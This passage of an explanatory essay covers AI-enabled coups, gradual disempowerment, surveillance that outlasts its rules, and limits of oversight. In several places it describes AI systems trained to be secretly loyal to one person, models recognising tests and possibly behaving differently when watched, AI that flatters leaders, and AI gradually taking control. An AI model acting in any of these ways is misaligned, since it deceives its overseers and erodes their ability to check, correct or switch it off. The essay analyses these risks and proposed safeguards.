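A head of government could replace those people with AI systems that obey only one person. Better surveillance would help, because a president who could search every official's messages could remove likely objectors before they found one another. Someone could also train an AI system to be secretly loyal to them, then wait for an army to adopt it. This would work only if the army couldn't see into the system. Or a few people at an AI company could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. If legislators didn't know what those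 systems could do, they might not prepare for such an attempt.

The report proposes several safeguards that would make AI systems and their owners more legible to others, such as independent checks for hidden loyalties and more openness about what new systems can do. It also recommends giving several bodies access to powerful systems and training AI to refuse to help with a coup. AI systems trained this way need not be more obedient than soldiers, but someone has to decide which orders they will refuse and stop the people in charge from retraining them.

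Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument depends on what AI systems might become able to do. It also assumes that one group gets far enough ahead of the others. Courts, rival parties and other parts of the army with equally good systems could detect a plot and organise against it.

### A state that needs its citizens less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose influence even if nobody tries to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. This need gives even an undemocratic government some reason to keep its population educated and reasonably content.

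In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from personal income tax and social security contributions. A government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to fund schools and listen to taxpayers. It also depends on police and soldiers, who may hesitate to fire on a crowd that could include their relatives. Officials have some discretion in applying the law, and they can object to an order, delay it or tell a journalist about it.

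If AI did most of the work, a state could live on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes from workers. It could replace many of its officials, police and soldiers with machines. It might still pay everyone an income, but people would depend on the state more than the state depended on them. In a milder version, people would live well but have little say in how society ran. In the worst version, they would struggle to meet their basic needs.

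People could lose influence without anyone planning it, because a country or company that insisted on human decisions might fall behind rivals that didn't. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which a company's board tries to overrule its AI and the share price plummets because the AI had a better strategy. In the same scenario, government officials find that they don't understand the AI running key services well enough to change it.

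Two parts of the argument depend directly on legibility. Kulveit and colleagues expect government by AI to become so complex that people struggle to criticise it, and any human review may itself rely on AI. They also expect states to foresee unrest and stop it before it can create pressure. Elections could continue, but voters would have trouble judging what the government was doing and would have little way to pressure it between elections.

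| Step in the argument | Part played by asymmetric legibility | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The state lives less on people's wages | None | A disputed parallel with oil-rich states |
| Machines replace people who could refuse orders | None | Chinese police hired fewer people after buying AI |
| Police identify protesters and deter others | The state sees people better | The Chinese study of facial recognition |
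| The state foresees unrest and prevents it | The state sees people better | Weak, since models predict individuals poorly |
| Government becomes too complex to criticise | People understand the state less | Many cases of secrecy, few of complexity alone |
| Competition rewards handing decisions to AI | None | Mostly projection |

Half of these steps would hold even if people could observe the state as well as it could observe them. A government that no longer needed its citizens could ignore them even if it published all its code. Asymmetric legibility has more effect on whether people would notice their influence declining and could organise against it.

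Oil-rich states are the closest real parallel to a government that doesn't depend on its people's work. The political scientist Michael Ross found that such countries tend to be less democratic. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over many decades, found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil, and it remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in where the government's money comes from, although Norway's oil didn't replace its workers, soldiers or officials.

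### Surveillance that outlasts its rules

Gradual change might give people time to respond, but that time won't help much if, as Alston and Carugati argue, mistakes against privacy are harder to undo than mistakes in favour of it.

Suppose a country adopts 20 new surveillance tools, and its rules turn out to be too loose for ten and too strict for the other ten. Later governments fix eight of the strict rules but only two of the loose ones. Although its lawmakers started with no bias, the country is left with eight rules that allow too much surveillance and two that allow too little, which Alston and Carugati call a ratchet.

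Excess surveillance may last partly because new limits often arrive late. American police can use a "geofence warrant" to ask for data on every phone that was near a crime scene. Google received a handful of these requests in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Supreme Court didn't hear a case about these warrants until April 2026. By then, Google had changed how it stored the data, which made the method largely obsolete.

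New limits also tend to apply only to future collection. When the Supreme Court restricted police access to phone-location records in 2018, its ruling didn't require police to delete the records they already had. Agencies can also share data despite legal limits. A lawsuit alleges that Oregon's state police let federal immigration authorities search state databases for years, despite a state law meant to restrict such cooperation.

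Surveillance can also expand faster than lawmakers respond. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, has put about 90,000 number-plate readers in roughly 6,000 American towns and cities. They record around 20 billion plates a month in a network that users can search nationally. The first comprehensive state law on such readers took effect in March 2026.

But governments can destroy data when they want to. After Britain's 2010 election, the new government scrapped national identity cards and had the register's hard drives shredded. It later deleted more than 1.7 million DNA profiles taken from innocent people and children. In 2025 a different government announced plans for a new digital identity scheme, which fits the idea that gains for privacy are easier to undo than losses. The ratchet is plausible, but the case for it rests on selected, mostly American examples, and nobody has counted how often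 mistakes in each direction last.

### When disclosure stops helping

Many remedies for opacity assume that overseers will understand a system once they have enough information about it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that this assumption becomes less true as AI systems outmatch the people who oversee them. The paper examines six ways of governing AI and links each to a different obstacle.

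| What makes oversight difficult | Example | Would disclosure fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company keeps its method secret | Risk scores in American courts | Yes |
| There are too many systems to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices in the US | Partly |
| Technical standards replace ideas such as "fairness" | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Inspectors can't count or measure what matters | Plans to copy nuclear inspections for AI | No |
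| The system behaves differently when someone tests it | Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | No |
| A company writes its own rules and judges itself | AI companies' voluntary safety commitments | No |

DWP's fraud model mostly belongs in the first row, since the department could fill in the 17 gaps in its public record. A model that can recognise a test is a harder problem, because even an inspector with complete access may not know how it will behave in ordinary use. Rost cites research in which leading models recognised tests with up to about 80% accuracy. That figure does not measure how often the models changed their behaviour as a result.

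Rost also rated each arrangement on six measures, including accountability and whether affected people could contest decisions. Medical devices were strained or failing on one measure, court risk scores and the AI Act on three, the UK institute on four, and voluntary commitments on all six. Medical devices often use more complex AI than court risk scores, but they did better because their regulator can demand evidence and order recalls. Voluntary commitments may have done badly simply because they are voluntary.

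These results are weak evidence that more capable AI is harder to govern. One person made all the ratings, and Rost acknowledges that six cases can't separate the effect of capable AI from that of weak institutions. Companies were also judging their own safety long before AI. Models that recognise when they are being tested are a problem more specific to AI, and better institutions alone may not solve it.

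Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers the extreme case of an AI system far more capable than any human institution. A parliament can delegate decisions to a central bank because it can judge the bank's work and take the power back. But such an AI system would understand parliament much better than parliament understood it.

People could still judge some results. A pensioner knows when a payment hasn't arrived, and a regulator can switch off a system without understanding how it works. But it would be hard to tell whether a different policy would have made people better off. If the system ran many essential services, switching it off might also cause more harm than leaving it on.

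### Would leaders lose control too?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, accepts that ordinary citizens could lose power but doubts that their leaders would. It argues that leaders would probably lose power only if AI were misaligned, meaning that it didn't do what the people in charge of it wanted. Otherwise, the heads of a few governments and AI companies could ask honest AI advisers where events were leading. These leaders would be few enough to agree on a way to stop the loss of power. People would still own companies and receive their profits, even if nobody earned a wage.

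The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours says it is "very uncertain" how likely gradual disempowerment is. Neither has data that could settle the question.

In the comments under the essay, Kulveit replied that formal power doesn't guarantee real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what they collect or how the government spends it. An AI system that serves a government could likewise follow the institution's interests while its human leaders merely sign off on decisions. If the system instead obeyed the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship.

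Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly, since the English beheaded one and overthrew another. The example is also imperfect because kings often had to give way to people whose money and soldiers they needed, while a ruler with enough AI might need neither. This makes control by a few people look more likely than control by nobody.

One of Kulveit's co-authors had a stronger reply, which was that leaders might see the danger and accept it. For example, they might choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let AI take over their domain afterwards. Rivals might then have to make the same choice to keep up. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The essay, when it tries to make the best case for the other side, adds that companies might sell AI that flatters people instead of telling them hard truths, so leaders might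 never get the warning they needed.

Leaders could also face asymmetric legibility themselves. A president might be able to look up anything about any citizen but have no way to check the AI that summarises the information, because the officials who once brought conflicting reports would be gone. A small group could therefore use AI to take control from everyone else and later lose that control to systems it couldn't check.

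The essay also argues that people shouldn't assume handing decisions to AI is bad, because human leaders are often selfish or incompetent and well-aligned AI might govern better. That is possible, but people would still need a way to find out if the results got worse, and to take the decisions back.

### Resistance, prediction and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual decline leave out the people who would fight it. In these accounts, each loss of influence leads to further losses, but none provokes enough opposition to reverse the process. Jedlička argues that people interpret new technologies and organise for or against them, sometimes before the technologies arrive, and that this makes sudden conflicts and changes of direction more likely than a steady decline.

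This criticism is fair, because Kulveit and colleagues say much more about the pressures towards AI than about who would resist them. They answer that people resist through the institutions that AI would weaken. A strike has less force if the employer can replace the strikers with software, and AI companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion. The Chinese evidence supports part of each view. People did protest, as Jedlička would expect, but police then bought more facial recognition, so conflict can speed up surveillance as well as stop it.

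Models are also poor at predicting individuals, which weakens the idea that states will foresee unrest. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million are planning a protest, and police have a model with the same error rates as the best register model in the Dutch birth contest. It would flag 640 of the planners and about 90,000 other people. That list would be of little use to a government that has to justify each arrest, but one that doesn't could ban everyone on it from trains for a week. The ban would anger tens of thousands of people who had no plans to protest.

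Better identification could weaken protest even if predictions of people's behaviour never improve much. Police may not need those predictions if a language model can find plans for a protest in people's messages, or if cameras can identify those who attended the last one. Fear of being identified may also keep some people at home, as research on chilling effects suggests. Encryption and masks would make identification harder, but governments can restrict both.

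Institutions have also backed down after people exposed what they were doing. Australia refunded the debts it had unlawfully collected, the Dutch government resigned over the childcare scandal, and Amsterdam abandoned its model. These cases are good evidence that automation doesn't make harm irreversible. But they happened in democracies that still depended on voters, taxpayers and human officials, so we can't infer from them what would happen if that dependence weakened. Some of the corrections also took years, and a government could adopt several newer systems in that time.

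Insiders also supplied some of the evidence against the Dutch and French benefit agencies. If agencies replace more of their staff with AI, fewer people will be able to notice and report wrongs. Software logs could preserve some of the same facts, but outsiders would need to know the logs existed and have the power to demand them.
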